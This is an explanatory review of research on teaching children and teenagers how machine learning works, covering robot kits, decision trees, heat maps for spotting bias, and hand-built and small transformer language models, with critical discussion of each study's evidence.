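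The Pitcher throws a table tennis ball at a target. Pupils record how far the ball flies at different motor speeds, then do by hand what training does automatically, adjusting a straight line to fit the recorded points. As they adjust it, the website displays the loss, a number for how badly the line fits. Finally, they let the computer find the best line and use it to choose a speed.

The Crawler, a cart with a jointed arm, learns to pull itself along by trial and error. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a number for each action in each position of the arm. Each number is an estimate of the reward that will follow, measured here as distance moved. At first the cart counts only the immediate reward and settles on a poor way of crawling. When pupils change a setting so that later rewards count too, it learns to make a movement that looks useless but prepares for a long pull. The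 table on the screen changes as the cart learns.

This is a fair picture of the three methods, which the researchers chose because pupils aged 12 to 17 can follow the mathematics. The evidence on learning is much weaker. Of the 23 participants in two holiday workshops, 14 joined the study, and they only rated their own knowledge on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.25 to 3.23 for nearest neighbours and from 1.23 to 2.92 for linear regression. Both rises were statistically significant, but after six or seven hours of teaching the averages were only close to 3, which meant "Heard something about it, but didn't really understand". A 4 meant having a bit of intuition for the method. Sydora and colleagues acknowledge that self-ratings may not reflect real understanding and call for performance tasks or transfer tests.

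AlphAI, a program that the French company Learning Robots sells with robot kits, is meant for children from about 8 years old. Absalon and Deneux (2025) explain that a child first steers the robot by remote control. The program stores each sensor reading with the action the child chose, immediately trains a model on these pairs, and can then let the robot drive itself.

While the robot drives, the screen can show the network's activity. In one line-following exercise, five sensors detect a black line on the floor, and each has connections to actions such as "go straight" and "turn left". Thicker connections have larger weights, and colours show which are active and which are growing or shrinking during training. In Absalon and Deneux's example, the line is under the fourth sensor, a connection with a weight of 6.59 links this sensor to a gentle right turn, and the robot makes that turn. Other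 views divide a chart into coloured regions to compare how the nearest-neighbours method and two networks would act on the same data.

This clarity depends on simple sensors. Absalon and Deneux note that nobody could see and understand every detail this way if the network analysed camera images. Engineers would also rarely need AI to make a robot follow a black line, since a short list of rules would do. *Introduction to Machine Learning with Robots and Playful Learning* (Olari, Cvejoski and Eide, 2021) describes a German project in which children set the weights of a small network and watched a simulated robot respond. With a weight of 1 between a distance sensor and a motor, a reading of 60 made the motor turn at speed 60, so the robot slowed down as it approached an object. One pupil made a similar point about rules, telling the researchers that "if-then" commands could have solved these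 tasks too.

The pupil had a point, and setting the weights by hand may cause a further problem. It clearly shows what a weight does, but a person does what training would normally do, and many pupils already believe that people write a model's behaviour. Olari and colleagues tried the activity with 24 pupils in grades 3 to 9 (roughly 8 to 15 years old) and asked how interesting and difficult it was, but not what they had learned. The third- and fourth-graders found it harder than the older pupils did. AlphAI's four-part course handles the problem better. Pupils draw the connections of a small network themselves in a stage called "programming", and in the next stage they supply examples and training sets the connections. They can then compare the two ways of producing the same kind of network.

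Absalon and Deneux summarise a 2022 test of this course with 138 French pupils in grades 3 to 5 (about 8 to 11 years old). The course took six hours, two of them with the robots. After it, 65% of pupils correctly answered whether AI can learn anything a human brain can learn, up from 39%, but a pupil could get this question right without knowing what a weight is. The share who agreed that perseverance matters in learning also rose, from 65% to 81%. The teachers had deliberately drawn this comparison with the robot, so the increase is better evidence for the effect of the discussion than of the display.

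Later work in Hong Kong comes closer to testing understanding of the methods. Kong, Yang and Chow spent six hours teaching 145 sixth-graders (about 11 or 12 years old) about neural networks, nearest neighbours and learning by reward with AlphAI robots. The pupils' understanding of machine learning concepts improved significantly between tests before and after the course, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the drawings from that of the robots or the teaching. *Teachers’ Perspectives on Teaching Machine Learning to Senior Primary Students* (2025) suggests where the displays stop helping. Sixteen Hong Kong teachers who had taught a similar course to pupils aged 11 to 13 were impressed by how well pupils compared the robots' ways of learning. However, they wanted more everyday examples for overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new cases, and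 backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each weight.

### Finding the lowest point

High-school students can study in more detail how training adjusts the numbers. *Beyond Black-Boxes* (Broll and Grover, 2024) describes a suite of activities on AI and cybersecurity for this age group. The poster by Broll and colleagues shows how the stages work for optimisation.

It starts with a game called "Find the Minimum". The students play the part of the algorithm and look for the lowest value of a function they cannot see. Suppose that the hidden function is (x − 5)². A student who tries x = 2 finds a height of 9, and at x = 3 the height is 4, so it makes sense to keep going right. Gradient descent, the method behind most neural network training, does this systematically by using the slope:

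new x = old x − step size × slope

At x = 2 the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.25, x moves to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, where the slope is −3, and then to 4.25. The steps shrink as the curve flattens near 5. In a real network, x would be a weight, the height of the curve would be the error, and the procedure would adjust a very large number of weights at once.

After the game, students read the algorithm in pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a program, before they move on to the blocks. There they can put scrambled code for each smaller goal in the right order, and finally look at the complete program. For adversarial examples, the blocks also show students whether their sequence is correct. The game shows only the search, not the data, so it complements a tree well, where pupils see the data but no gradual adjustment. Seven high-school teachers commented on an early version. In the poster,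 Broll and colleagues predict that students who stop early will still get the general idea, and they plan to study this.

### Before children can read a chart

Most of these displays require reading, and many require some understanding of coordinates. PopBots, a kit from the MIT Media Lab for children aged 4 to 6, uses a social robot and a tablet instead. Children build, program and train the robot, then see the effects of what they did in its responses.

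The activities in *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019) cover knowledge-based systems, supervised machine learning and generative AI. In a knowledge-based system, the robot works from facts and rules it has been given. These topics are well suited to correcting the belief that people program everything, because children see a machine that follows given rules alongside one that learns from examples.

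Williams, Park and colleagues (2019) evaluated the PopBots curriculum with 80 pre-kindergarten and kindergarten children. They found that the robot, as both a companion and something to program, helped young children grasp AI concepts, and they identified the teaching approaches that had the greatest effect. However, a robot companion may also strengthen young children's tendency to attribute feelings to machines.

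Others have since developed courses for the same ages. Researchers at the Education University of Hong Kong created "AI for Kids" in 2022. It uses interactive storybooks, music and activities about protecting the ocean with children aged 3 to 6. According to 360info, an evaluation found that children became better at recognising patterns and sorting objects, and understood that AI can make errors. The first two skills are useful, but children can improve at them without learning how a machine does the same tasks. In the United States, *AI Education for Young Children*, a theoretical paper presented in April 2026, describes how a researcher designed a curriculum with two pre-kindergarten and two kindergarten teachers.

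### From six foods to millions of numbers

One objection to all these small models is that children learn little from them about the systems they actually use. The food tree has two questions, each about something a child can taste. An image recogniser may have millions of weights, and hardly any of them has a meaning that anyone could put into words. Even a huge tree wouldn't show children this difficulty, because its questions would still be readable. Martin, Deneux and Chevalier (2024), the developers of AlphAI, accept part of the objection. They write in *From Automaton to AI Robot* that a trained robot is harder to debug because it is impossible to discern why a neural network produced a particular output.

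Small models are meant to correct a few basic misconceptions, such as that somebody wrote the rules or that the computer looks the answer up, and they don't have to be large to do that. A child who has built the food tree has seen that the limit of 14 g came from the cards, that different cards would have given a different limit, and that the tree works without the cards. All three points also apply to large networks, including the language models behind chatbots.

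This reply is stronger for some small models than for others. The tree is good evidence against the idea that models look things up, but nearest neighbours does look things up. Neither resembles the gradual adjustment of weights, which Lane's animation and the minimum game show better. No small model helps much to explain why a large model gave a particular answer, which is what a child is most likely to ask about it. Designers have to add that explanation afterwards.

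None of these studies tested whether the beliefs carry over from small models to large ones. The Paderborn pupils classified a strawberry with a food tree, the LEGO participants rated themselves, and the French question was about the limits of AI. Absalon and Deneux plan to build toy versions of generative AI to narrow the gap between small and large models, which suggests they don't expect pupils to make the connection unaided.

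Researchers could directly test whether small models shape what pupils believe about large ones by giving the German inventory on phones and chatbots to three classes: one that had built decision trees from cards, one that had used nearest neighbours, and one that had only trained models in Teachable Machine. If small models do shape those beliefs, the class that built trees should do best on the question about stored data, and the nearest-neighbour class may well do worst.

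## Do heat maps help children notice a model's errors and bias?

Designers can help explain a large image recogniser's answer with a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected it. If the model calls a toy bear a dinosaur, a child might see that the colour is on the sofa rather than the toy. Engineers have found real faults this way. The evidence that children can do the same comes mainly from one study. In another experiment, people who compared heat maps chose a biased model over a fair one more than half the time.

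### From features to colours

An image network turns a picture into a set of small grids, one for each feature it detects. Each number in a grid is the strength of that feature in one part of the picture. To make a class activation map for "bear", the program multiplies each grid by a weight, which is the importance of that feature for "bear", and adds up the results place by place:

heat at a place = (weight 1 × feature 1 there) + (weight 2 × feature 2 there) + …

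The program then stretches this grid to the size of the picture and lays it on top in colour.

Suppose the toy classifier divides each picture into four parts and detects only two features, fur and redness. The child always photographed the bear on the red sofa, so training gave redness a weight of 1 for "bear" and fur a weight of 0.5.

| Part of the picture | Fur | Redness | Heat for "bear" | Heat after retraining |
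|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left: the bear's head | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Top right: the edge of the sofa | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left: the bear's legs on the sofa | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Bottom right: only sofa | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The heat in the bottom right corner is 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5, the highest on the map, although there is no bear there. The child has a good reason to photograph the bear on the white table as well and train the model again. The last column shows the heat for the same picture if the new weights are 1 for fur and 0.1 for redness. The hottest part is then the bear's head.

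A map made this way exactly breaks down the last step of the calculation. Before retraining, the four heat values average 3, which is also the model's raw score for "bear" (leaving aside any fixed bias term). The program then turns the raw scores into percentages.

This method works only if the network averages each feature grid and calculates its scores directly from those averages. Grad-CAM, a more general version, weights each feature by how much the category's score would change if the feature's values changed slightly, averaged over the grid. According to *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis*, a survey of such methods, Grad-CAM then sets negative totals to zero, because only evidence for the category is of interest. If redness counts against "dinosaur", the sofa will therefore be blank on the dinosaur map, and the map won't show a child why the answer wasn't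 "dinosaur".

Real networks detect far more than two features, and the heat map adds them together, so the child learns that the bottom right corner mattered but not that it mattered because it was red.

### Doctors, nurses and hairstyles

*Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, includes an example that would suit a classroom. The researchers took 250 pictures of doctors and 250 of nurses from an image search engine and trained a network to tell them apart. The heat maps showed that the model relied on people's faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They reduced the bias by adding pictures of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures in each category the same.

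The heat maps alone did not establish that the model had learned a gender stereotype, because a coloured face could also mean that the model relied on age, glasses or a surgical mask. The researchers knew the stereotype, recognised the pattern, and found its source by counting the pictures.

They also knew which parts of the picture should count, which depends on the task. A coloured face is a warning sign when a model is telling doctors from nurses, but a good sign when a phone is recognising its owner's face. For the phone, a coloured background would be the warning sign. A child who hasn't thought about what should matter for the task can't tell a good map from a bad one.

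A single heat map is also not enough to identify bias. For *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020), researchers examined 50 Grad-CAM maps by hand for each subgroup and each model. They decided beforehand to count colour on the face, head, hair or headwear typical of one gender as a sign of gender bias. They then compared two ways of summarising the maps: the share of maps with these signs that belonged to wrong answers, and the share of all maps that had these signs. The second worked better because it also reflected how bias contributed to correct answers. For example, a model may correctly identify a female nurse by relying on her hair, and a class that looks at heat maps only after mistakes would miss this.

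### A study with 10- to 14-year-olds

Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainability to help children understand Gender Bias in AI*, tested whether heat maps could help children understand this topic, which earlier research had found difficult for students. They built an online learning platform around a gender-biased classifier and used Grad-CAM heat maps to show what its predictions were based on. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches in Primary Education* (2025) adds that the training pictures came from COCO, Microsoft's collection of photographs of common objects. The model combined an image network with a second network of a type often used for sequences such as sentences.

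An invented example shows how a heat map could help. A model is trained on pictures in which most people in kitchens are women, and it labels a man at a cooker "woman". Without a map, pupils may blame the error on a blurred photograph or the man's long hair. If the map colours the cooker and leaves the man blank, they have something specific to explain, and the training pictures are an obvious place to look.

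Seventy-eight pupils aged 10 to 14 took part. Their understanding of bias as gender discrimination improved significantly, and they became better at recognising biased predictions when they used the model with explanations. Melsión and colleagues conclude that such a model is suitable for educational programmes.

This is encouraging, because recognising a biased prediction is closer to what children need outside school than defining bias is. But the study's abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement, and doesn't compare these pupils with others who saw the same predictions without heat maps. A platform that tells pupils about gender bias and shows them examples would probably teach them something even without heat maps. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the platform as a whole than for Grad-CAM.

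There is little comparable research. The 2025 review found 23 papers on explainable AI in primary education, and only two used it to teach children about AI. In the second, by Alonso, children at workshops in a research centre used a Scratch program in which four classifiers voted on the roles of basketball players. The program explained its answers in text as well as pictures, and the children judged the explanations before learning how it produced them. Because the classifiers use readable questions and rules, a sentence can name the feature that mattered, which a heat map can't do.

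### Breaking the classifier on purpose

*Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom game in which pupils aged 10 to 15 look for a model's errors themselves. The game was made by the team behind the Finnish version of Teachable Machine. The teacher chooses a category, such as "doctor", "bear" or "astronaut", and pupils join on their phones or laptops by scanning a QR code. They try to get the highest confidence score they can for that category by putting on glasses, changing the lighting or holding things up to the camera. The classroom screen shows the best attempts, with a small picture of each, so that pupils can pick up ideas from one another.

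The teacher can then unlock the pictures the model learned from and a class activation map of whatever is in front of the camera. In one example, a player scores highly for "doctor", and the map colours a white shirt, a pen in a pocket and a shoe string that presumably stands in for a stethoscope.

A better example of an error is an empty drinking glass that the model classifies as an astronaut with high confidence. The heat map shows which part of the picture contributed most to this result. Every astronaut in the training data has a round glass visor, which Hilke and colleagues say might be the reason for the error. Pupils could test this. If the model also classifies a round white plate as an astronaut, the shape probably matters. If it doesn't, but it classifies a square glass bottle as one, the shine or transparency of the glass is a better guess.

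Working in this order makes good use of a heat map. Pupils see from the score that something is wrong, use the map to narrow down where to look, find a possible cause in the training data, and test it with another object. If they stopped at the map, they would learn only that the glass mattered, which they already knew.

The map is also coarser than it looks. According to an earlier version of the paper by Hilke and colleagues (2025), it comes from a 7 by 7 grid. For a picture 224 pixels wide, each grid position covers a 32 by 32 pixel square, so a pen and the pocket around it may well fall into the same square. The smooth colours come from stretching 49 numbers over the whole picture, so pupils shouldn't read much into exactly where a coloured patch ends.

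Some features of the game could hinder learning. A pupil can copy the leader's white shirt and score well without thinking about why it works, although the teacher can hide the scores. A pupil dressed as a doctor hasn't clearly fooled the model, since a person might give the same answer. Hilke and colleagues list skin tone among the features that can affect image classifiers, so some pupils' faces may score higher or lower for "doctor" than their classmates' faces. That could lead to a valuable discussion, but it would be unkind to let pupils discover it on a public scoreboard. A teacher could test the category beforehand and choose "bear" if in doubt.

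Hilke and colleagues had not yet measured what pupils learn from the game but planned to. No results seem to have appeared by December 2026. Hilke and colleagues recommend the game for pupils who already know about training data, labels and confidence scores, as part of a longer project in which pupils make their own apps. A future study should therefore check what the game adds to that project, ideally by giving some classes the heat map and others only the training data.

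### Choosing the biased model

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested whether people can tell a fair model from a biased one by its heat maps. They trained three face-recognition models on artificial faces. The fair model's training data were balanced. One biased model's data showed light-skinned faces only from the front, and the other's showed dark-skinned faces only from the front. In an online experiment, each of 40 participants made 32 comparisons between maps from pairs of these models. The researchers discuss the results in terms of non-expert users, not children.

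Participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance (p = .36), when the alternative was a model trained on dark-skinned faces only from the front. When the alternative was trained on light-skinned faces only from the front, they did worse than chance, choosing the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = .005). Their confidence in their choices didn't reliably match the models' fairness either.

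If the test treated every choice as independent, the second result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because each person made many choices and may have kept choosing out of the same habit. But even if the true figure were 50%, the maps would not have helped.

The type of bias probably explains much of this. The models' training data lacked side views, and a heat map only colours parts of the picture being classified, so it couldn't show that other photographs were missing. Participants saw colours on a face whichever model they were considering. A heat map could highlight a model's reliance on a red sofa or a round visor, because the misleading feature is in the picture.

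For this reason the experiment doesn't contradict Melsión and colleagues' findings. Their pupils used a platform designed to teach them about gender bias, whereas these participants had to judge models by comparing maps. Rodrigues and colleagues also used a different method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the model's score backwards through the network and divides it among the individual pixels. Coarser Grad-CAM maps might have been easier to read, but they could not have shown the missing side views.

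### Where the colour lies and why

*A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* gives an example of how hard heat maps can be to interpret, using a classifier that judges whether a person looks young. The classifier judged one picture correctly, but its Grad-CAM map highlighted the background. It judged another incorrectly, and the map highlighted the forehead and chin, where most people would look for signs of age. A child who trusted the classifier whenever its map looked sensible would have accepted the wrong answer.

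The same paper criticises Grad-CAM for not showing how the model's answer would change if the picture were different, or why the highlighted areas mattered. If the heat map highlights a bear's neck, the model may be responding to the fur there or to a red ribbon. Finding out which requires testing the model on a picture of the bear without its ribbon.

The main danger is therefore that a heat map will falsely reassure children. A child who sees colour on the background has a reason to doubt the model. If the colour is on the bear, the map can seem to prove that the model recognises bears as people do, when it shows only that something in that area raised the score. In the medical survey, the maps showed that a model had relied on the edge of the image instead of the lungs. If the colour had been on the lungs, doctors would still have needed to test whether the model was responding to signs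 of disease.

The quality of the maps may also depend on whose face is shown. *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?* (2023) examined systems that detect attempts to fool a face recogniser, for instance with a photograph, and found that the quality of Grad-CAM explanations differed between male and female faces. Heat maps used to teach children about gender bias could therefore be biased themselves.

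### What belongs next to a heat map

Pupils should decide which parts of an image ought to matter before they see the model's heat map. In *Designing Learning Experiences to Teach About Human-Centered XAI*, katelyn98 describes an exercise used with university students in guest lectures at Carnegie Mellon University. The students coloured the parts of a photograph they thought mattered most for recognising a Doberman, then compared their drawings with the model's map. The drawings also differed from one another, which helps to show that there is no single correct map. Ten-year-olds could do the same with crayons and a printed photograph, although nobody seems to have tested whether this makes them better at finding errors.

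The training pictures should be easy to open from the map, as they are in the Finnish game once the teacher has unlocked them. Pupils also need questions to ask about the pictures. In Goethe-Institut's card activity *The Biased Machine*, a "machine" selects people for a rescue team using examples of earlier candidates. Many of the successful candidates happened to carry a blue backpack. Pupils choose again using relevant criteria, such as training and teamwork, and discuss who was unfairly left out. They then return to the training cards and ask whether the backpack caused those candidates to succeed or was just common among the examples, and whether there were enough different kinds of successful candidate. Pupils can ask the same questions when a heat map highlights a sofa, visor or hairstyle.

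An interface can encourage children to test a heat map by letting them cover or replace the coloured area and see the new score at once. It can also keep the maps from earlier pictures, for both right and wrong answers, so that children can count how often the colour falls on the background. A short caption under each map could read, "The coloured parts raised the score for 'bear' the most. The answer may still be wrong."

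None of this would reveal the missing side views in the face-recognition experiment. To find that gap, pupils have to count errors separately for each group and each kind of picture. If a model recognises 18 out of 20 side views of dark-skinned faces but only 11 out of 20 of light-skinned faces, it works worse on side views of light-skinned faces, even if its heat maps look reasonable.

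## How can a language model be opened to children?

A heat map colours a picture, but the AI that children most often talk to produces text. Chatbots run on language models, which developers train to continue a piece of text. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most models work with tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Commercial language models are far too large for a child to inspect, so teachers and researchers have tried tiny models that pupils make themselves, and some have let children question the chatbot about its answers.

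### A language model made from three sentences

Swift (2026), in *LLMs Unplugged*, presents a set of activities from the Australian National University that need only paper, a pencil and a die. Pupils take a few pages of a children's book, ignore capital letters, treat each punctuation mark as a word, and keep a tally of which word follows which. Three invented sentences are enough to show the method:

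The bear eats the fish. The bear sees the dinosaur. The dinosaur sees the bear.

The word "the" occurs six times. The next word is "bear" three times, "dinosaur" twice and "fish" once. To turn these counts into probabilities, the child divides each by the total:

probability of a next word = number of times it came next ÷ number of times any word came next

After "the", the next word is "bear" with a probability of 3/6 (50%), "dinosaur" with 2/6 (33%) and "fish" with 1/6 (17%). Children can then roll the die to choose the word, with three of its numbers assigned to "bear", two to "dinosaur" and one to "fish".

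| Current word | Next words and counts | Numbers on the die |
|---|---|---|
| the | bear 3, dinosaur 2, fish 1 | 1–3 bear, 4–5 dinosaur, 6 fish |
| bear | eats 1, sees 1, full stop 1 | 1–2 eats, 3–4 sees, 5–6 full stop |
| dinosaur | sees 1, full stop 1 | 1–3 sees, 4–6 full stop |
| fish | full stop 1 | no roll needed |
| eats | the 1 | no roll needed |
| sees | the 2 | no roll needed |
| full stop | the 2 | no roll needed |

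This table is the whole model. Suppose the child starts with "the" and rolls a 5, which gives "dinosaur". A 2 then gives "sees", and "the" follows automatically. A 6 gives "fish", followed by the full stop. The result, "The dinosaur sees the fish", has a probability of 2/6 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1 in 36, and isn't one of the three training sentences. The child doesn't need those sentences once the table is complete, so the activity can help counter the belief that a model stores its examples and looks for a match.

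The model also writes badly, for reasons a child can find in the table. Half of its sentences will have only two words, because "The bear.", "The dinosaur." and "The fish." each have a probability of 1/6. It chooses each next word using only the current one, so the options after "bear" are the same whether the word comes at the start or the end of a sentence. It can never write a verb after "fish", because none followed "fish" in the training text. A child who wants the fish to swim has to add a sentence to that text and update the tallies.

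One of Swift's further lessons uses the last two words as context instead of one. In the example, the model can then no longer produce "The fish.", because no training sentence begins that way, but it can still produce "The bear." With three words of context, it can produce neither and can only repeat the three sentences it learned from. A longer context needs much more text and a much bigger table. Seven words, counting the full stop, make 7 possible contexts of one word, 49 of two words and 343 of three.

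### Who has used the paper version

Swift describes a 90-minute session for groups of 5 to 50 people of high-school age or older. Participants train a model by hand, generate sentences from it, and then use a printed booklet with the counts from a text of 5,000 to 10,000 words. Younger pupils can do a version without tallies or dice, in which they cut up the text with scissors and sort the words into buckets.

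About 400 people took part in these activities over a year. Some were school pupils or undergraduates, but most were senior leaders in the Australian Public Service. Swift didn't test what participants knew before or after and had no control group, so the only evidence is their reactions. They enjoyed reading their sentences aloud, and their questions about language models often became sharper afterwards. Many said the activity had given them a new idea of how such models work. It is unknown whether it would give a ten-year-old the same idea.

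### Watching noise turn into text

A table of counts contains no neural network, but the Little Language Machine lets pupils train a real one. The website comes from the Finnish university that developed the classroom version of Teachable Machine. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes how the site trains a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on the pupil's own computer. A transformer turns the preceding tokens into numbers, updates each token's numbers using those of earlier tokens, and calculates a probability for every possible next token.

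The pupil picks a collection of texts, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, or uploads one, and a display shows whether the collection is large enough for the chosen model. The smallest model has two million adjustable numbers and works letter by letter. The pupil can ask for text at any point during training. At first the model produces random characters, but within minutes its output usually becomes more coherent.

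The screen also shows the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token. For one prediction, the usual formula is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

An untrained model choosing among 50 characters gives each a probability of about 2%, so its loss is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. When it gives the right character a probability of 50%, the loss is about 0.7. Training adjusts the model's numbers to lower the average loss over the whole training text. Pupils who watch the loss fall as the model's writing improves can see that the change is gradual and that nobody is writing rules for spelling.

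Pope and Tedre tried the website with 162 first-year students at a Finnish university, rather than with children. The students were taking an introductory computing course that had not yet covered machine learning. They answered the same written questions about why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text before and after a homework task with the website. The share who named the training data as a cause rose from 13% to 38%. Misconceptions, such as blaming a failed web search or a bad translation from English into Finnish, fell from 37 mentions to 10.

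Like the German museum workshop, the study had no control group, so the activity may not have caused all of the change. The statistical test (z = 5.09, p < .001) also treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different people, but the rise is large enough to remain significant under a more suitable test.

It is harder to decide whether the new answers were better. Many students wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short. This explains the mistakes of a model trained in a browser for ten minutes, but it is a poor explanation for most mistakes by a commercial chatbot, which has trained on an enormous amount of text. Some students may have learned why the small model fails and assumed that large ones fail for the same reason. Even after the activity, more than 60% of students did not mention training data.

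### Teenagers who build babyGPTs

School pupils have also trained small transformers, though the published studies involve teenagers. *Building babyGPTs* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai, 2025) describes a workshop for 35 American ninth-graders, aged 14 and 15, who met for 90 minutes a day for five days. All had taken at least a year of programming lessons. They first made a table-based model, then put together texts for a "babyGPT", a very small transformer.

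The paper follows one team of three pupils, chosen because their records were the most complete. The pupils pasted scripts of their favourite Marvel films into a file, 80,050 tokens in all. A researcher trained their model that night, once for five minutes and once for an hour, because the school had blocked pupils from the part of the computer needed for training. The next day the pupils asked the model for an evil Captain America and got lines such as "He was a radiation". They noticed that the output didn't show who was speaking and that the story didn't progress. They also argued about using other people's scripts, with one pupil thinking copyright ruled it out and another thinking the creators should get credit.

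This shows that teenagers can do the work and that it gives them plenty to discuss. It doesn't measure what they learned, and the other 32 pupils hardly appear.

*Building to Understand* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at understanding. Sixteen teenagers, again aged 14 or 15, spent a week at a science centre building models that wrote recipes, song lyrics, graduation speeches and, in one case, horror films about the cartoon dog Bluey. Before that, they had acted out an artificial neuron, with different people playing the inputs and weights.

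They also experimented with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program chooses the next token. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the bear table, the probabilities after "the" are 50%, 33% and 17%. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to 64%, 29% and 7%, so "bear" comes up more often. A temperature of 2 changes them to 42%, 34% and 24%, so "fish" comes up more often. The teenagers compared outputs at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, and several could explain what the setting did, including one who said that the model would "be all weird" if it was too high.

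They also came to see that people design the data. A girl from a Nigerian-American family added Nigerian recipes to her group's collection, and a boy from a Dominican family added Dominican ones. A boy who had worked on the graduation speeches said that if the model made a bad decision, "we're responsible because we gave it the information it needs".

The teenagers' ideas about how the model produces its text were much less settled. Some said that it predicts the most probable next token. Others thought it gives the most common answer, an average answer or a condensed version of the data, or that it searches the data each time. The same person often held several of these ideas. One girl mentioned the probability of word tokens, but also said that models "search data and then it gives you the output". The researchers deliberately didn't count how many teenagers held each idea, and they analysed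 only the last three days, so the paper can't show whether the searching idea became more or less common. It does show that teenagers can still hold this idea after a week of building models.

The way the models were trained may have helped it persist. The teenagers wrote the number of training rounds on an order form, the researchers ran the training overnight, and the finished model was ready in the morning. As with Teachable Machine, they saw what went into the model and what came out, but not how its numbers changed during training. The Little Language Machine would let a similar group watch those changes, and a study of 14-year-olds using it would be more useful than another with university students.

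### Tools for schools and younger children

SoekiaGPT, from the Schwyz University of Teacher Education in Switzerland, runs on a computer, unlike the paper table, but uses a classical statistical model instead of a transformer's neural network. *SoekiaGPT ein didaktisches Sprachmodell* (Hielscher, 2024) presents it as a way to explain text generators to lower and upper secondary pupils, from about age 12. *Statistische Sprachmodelle selbst konstruieren und explorieren mit SoekiaGPT* (Hielscher, Döbeli Honegger et al., 2025) presents it as a tool for pupils to construct and explore statistical language models themselves. Nobody seems to have published a study of what pupils learn from it.

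The teachers' guide, *SoekiaGPT Handreichung für Lehrpersonen*, describes the tool as a simplification. It also suggests discussing how far language models resemble search engines, on the grounds that both search and analyse a large collection of documents, store the results efficiently and use them to respond to an input. The comparison is fair for SoekiaGPT, but teachers should be careful with it because many pupils already believe that a chatbot searches its training data for every answer, and they could easily take the comparison as confirmation. It would help to ask when the analysis of the documents ends and what the model still needs from them afterwards.

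Primary-age children can use *Little Language Models* (Dhariwal and Dhariwal, 2025), which is free and designed for ages 8 to 16. Children build models from their own data and use them to make art, music and games. This is meant to introduce them to ideas such as bias and probability. In *Kids are learning how to make their own little language models*, Mulligan reports that a 10-year-old who was among the first to try it found it "very interesting to learn how it works", but one child's comment is little evidence of how much children learn.

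The German *TINA Booklet* covers more of the process than a word table does. TINA is a character who represents a language model in training, and learners follow her as she takes texts apart, recognises patterns and finally learns to make responsible decisions. However, the story presents the model as a girl who goes to school, and thinking of AI as a kind of person is one of the main sources of children's misconceptions about it.

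### Does a chatbot "work the same way"?

Swift wants participants to learn that ChatGPT and their handmade model "work the same way". Much of this is true. Both produce text one piece at a time, and each new piece becomes part of the text that determines the next. Both choose by weighted chance, which is why a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Both get their numbers from text rather than from a programmer's rules, and both can write sentences that nobody has written before.

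The most basic difference is that a chatbot calculates its probabilities instead of looking them up in a table. A table wouldn't work because nearly all of it would be empty. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 2.5 billion contexts of two tokens, and the number of ten-token contexts has 47 digits. Almost none of those sequences have ever occurred in any text. A network can handle new sequences because it represents similar words with similar numbers. If its training text includes many animals that see things, it can give "sees" a reasonable probability after "fish" even if the text never mentions a fish that sees. The handmade model can't do this because it treats "fish" and "bear" as unrelated.

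The calculation can also use far more than one word. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on an earlier generation of its models, gives a limit of three hours of video. A chatbot can use a detail from the beginning of a long conversation, whereas the bear model can no longer use the start of a sentence by the time it reaches the verb.

Developers also train language models further after they have learned to predict text. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, developers trained that model on pairs of instructions and responses, human preferences and examples of tool use. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, with material on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and proving theorems. After such training, the model's probabilities reflect which answers people preferred and which lines of reasoning led to correct solutions, as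 well as how often words follow each other in existing text.

Swift has paper versions of some of these stages. In the lesson on human feedback, pupils generate several sentences, vote, add 1 to the counts that produced the sentence they prefer and subtract 1 from those that produced a rejected one. Suppose the class prefers "The bear eats the fish." to "The bear." The count for a full stop after "bear" drops from 1 to 0, which removes the fragment but also prevents any sentence from ending with "bear". "The dinosaur sees the bear" then has to continue, and becomes "The dinosaur sees the bear eats the fish." A child can see that feedback on one answer changes others, sometimes for the worse. In the lesson on tools, certain words interrupt the writing while a person or object supplies a result, much as a chatbot might pause to use a calculator.

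None of the lessons covers training to reason, and most groups do only the two basic lessons and the booklet, plus one on temperature if they have two hours. The conclusion Swift heard most often was that language models are "just" doing probability and randomness at scale, and are not reasoning or understanding. The first half of that conclusion follows from the activity, but the second doesn't, because choosing one word at a time doesn't show how much work goes into each choice. A mathematician dictating a proof also produces it one word at a time. A pupil who leaves convinced that chatbots cannot solve problems has replaced one misconception with another, and will see the mistake the next time they ask a chatbot for help with mathematics.

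A teacher could say more accurately, "A chatbot also writes one piece at a time and picks each piece by chance. But it calculates the chances from everything in the conversation, and people trained it further to give useful answers and work through problems."

### Why not ask the chatbot?

A child who wants to know why a chatbot gave a certain answer will probably ask it. The chatbot's explanation is a weak substitute for opening the model, even though it is usually friendly, clear and at the right reading level. The chatbot produces the explanation in the same way as any other text, by generating a likely continuation of the conversation rather than by reporting the calculation behind its answer.

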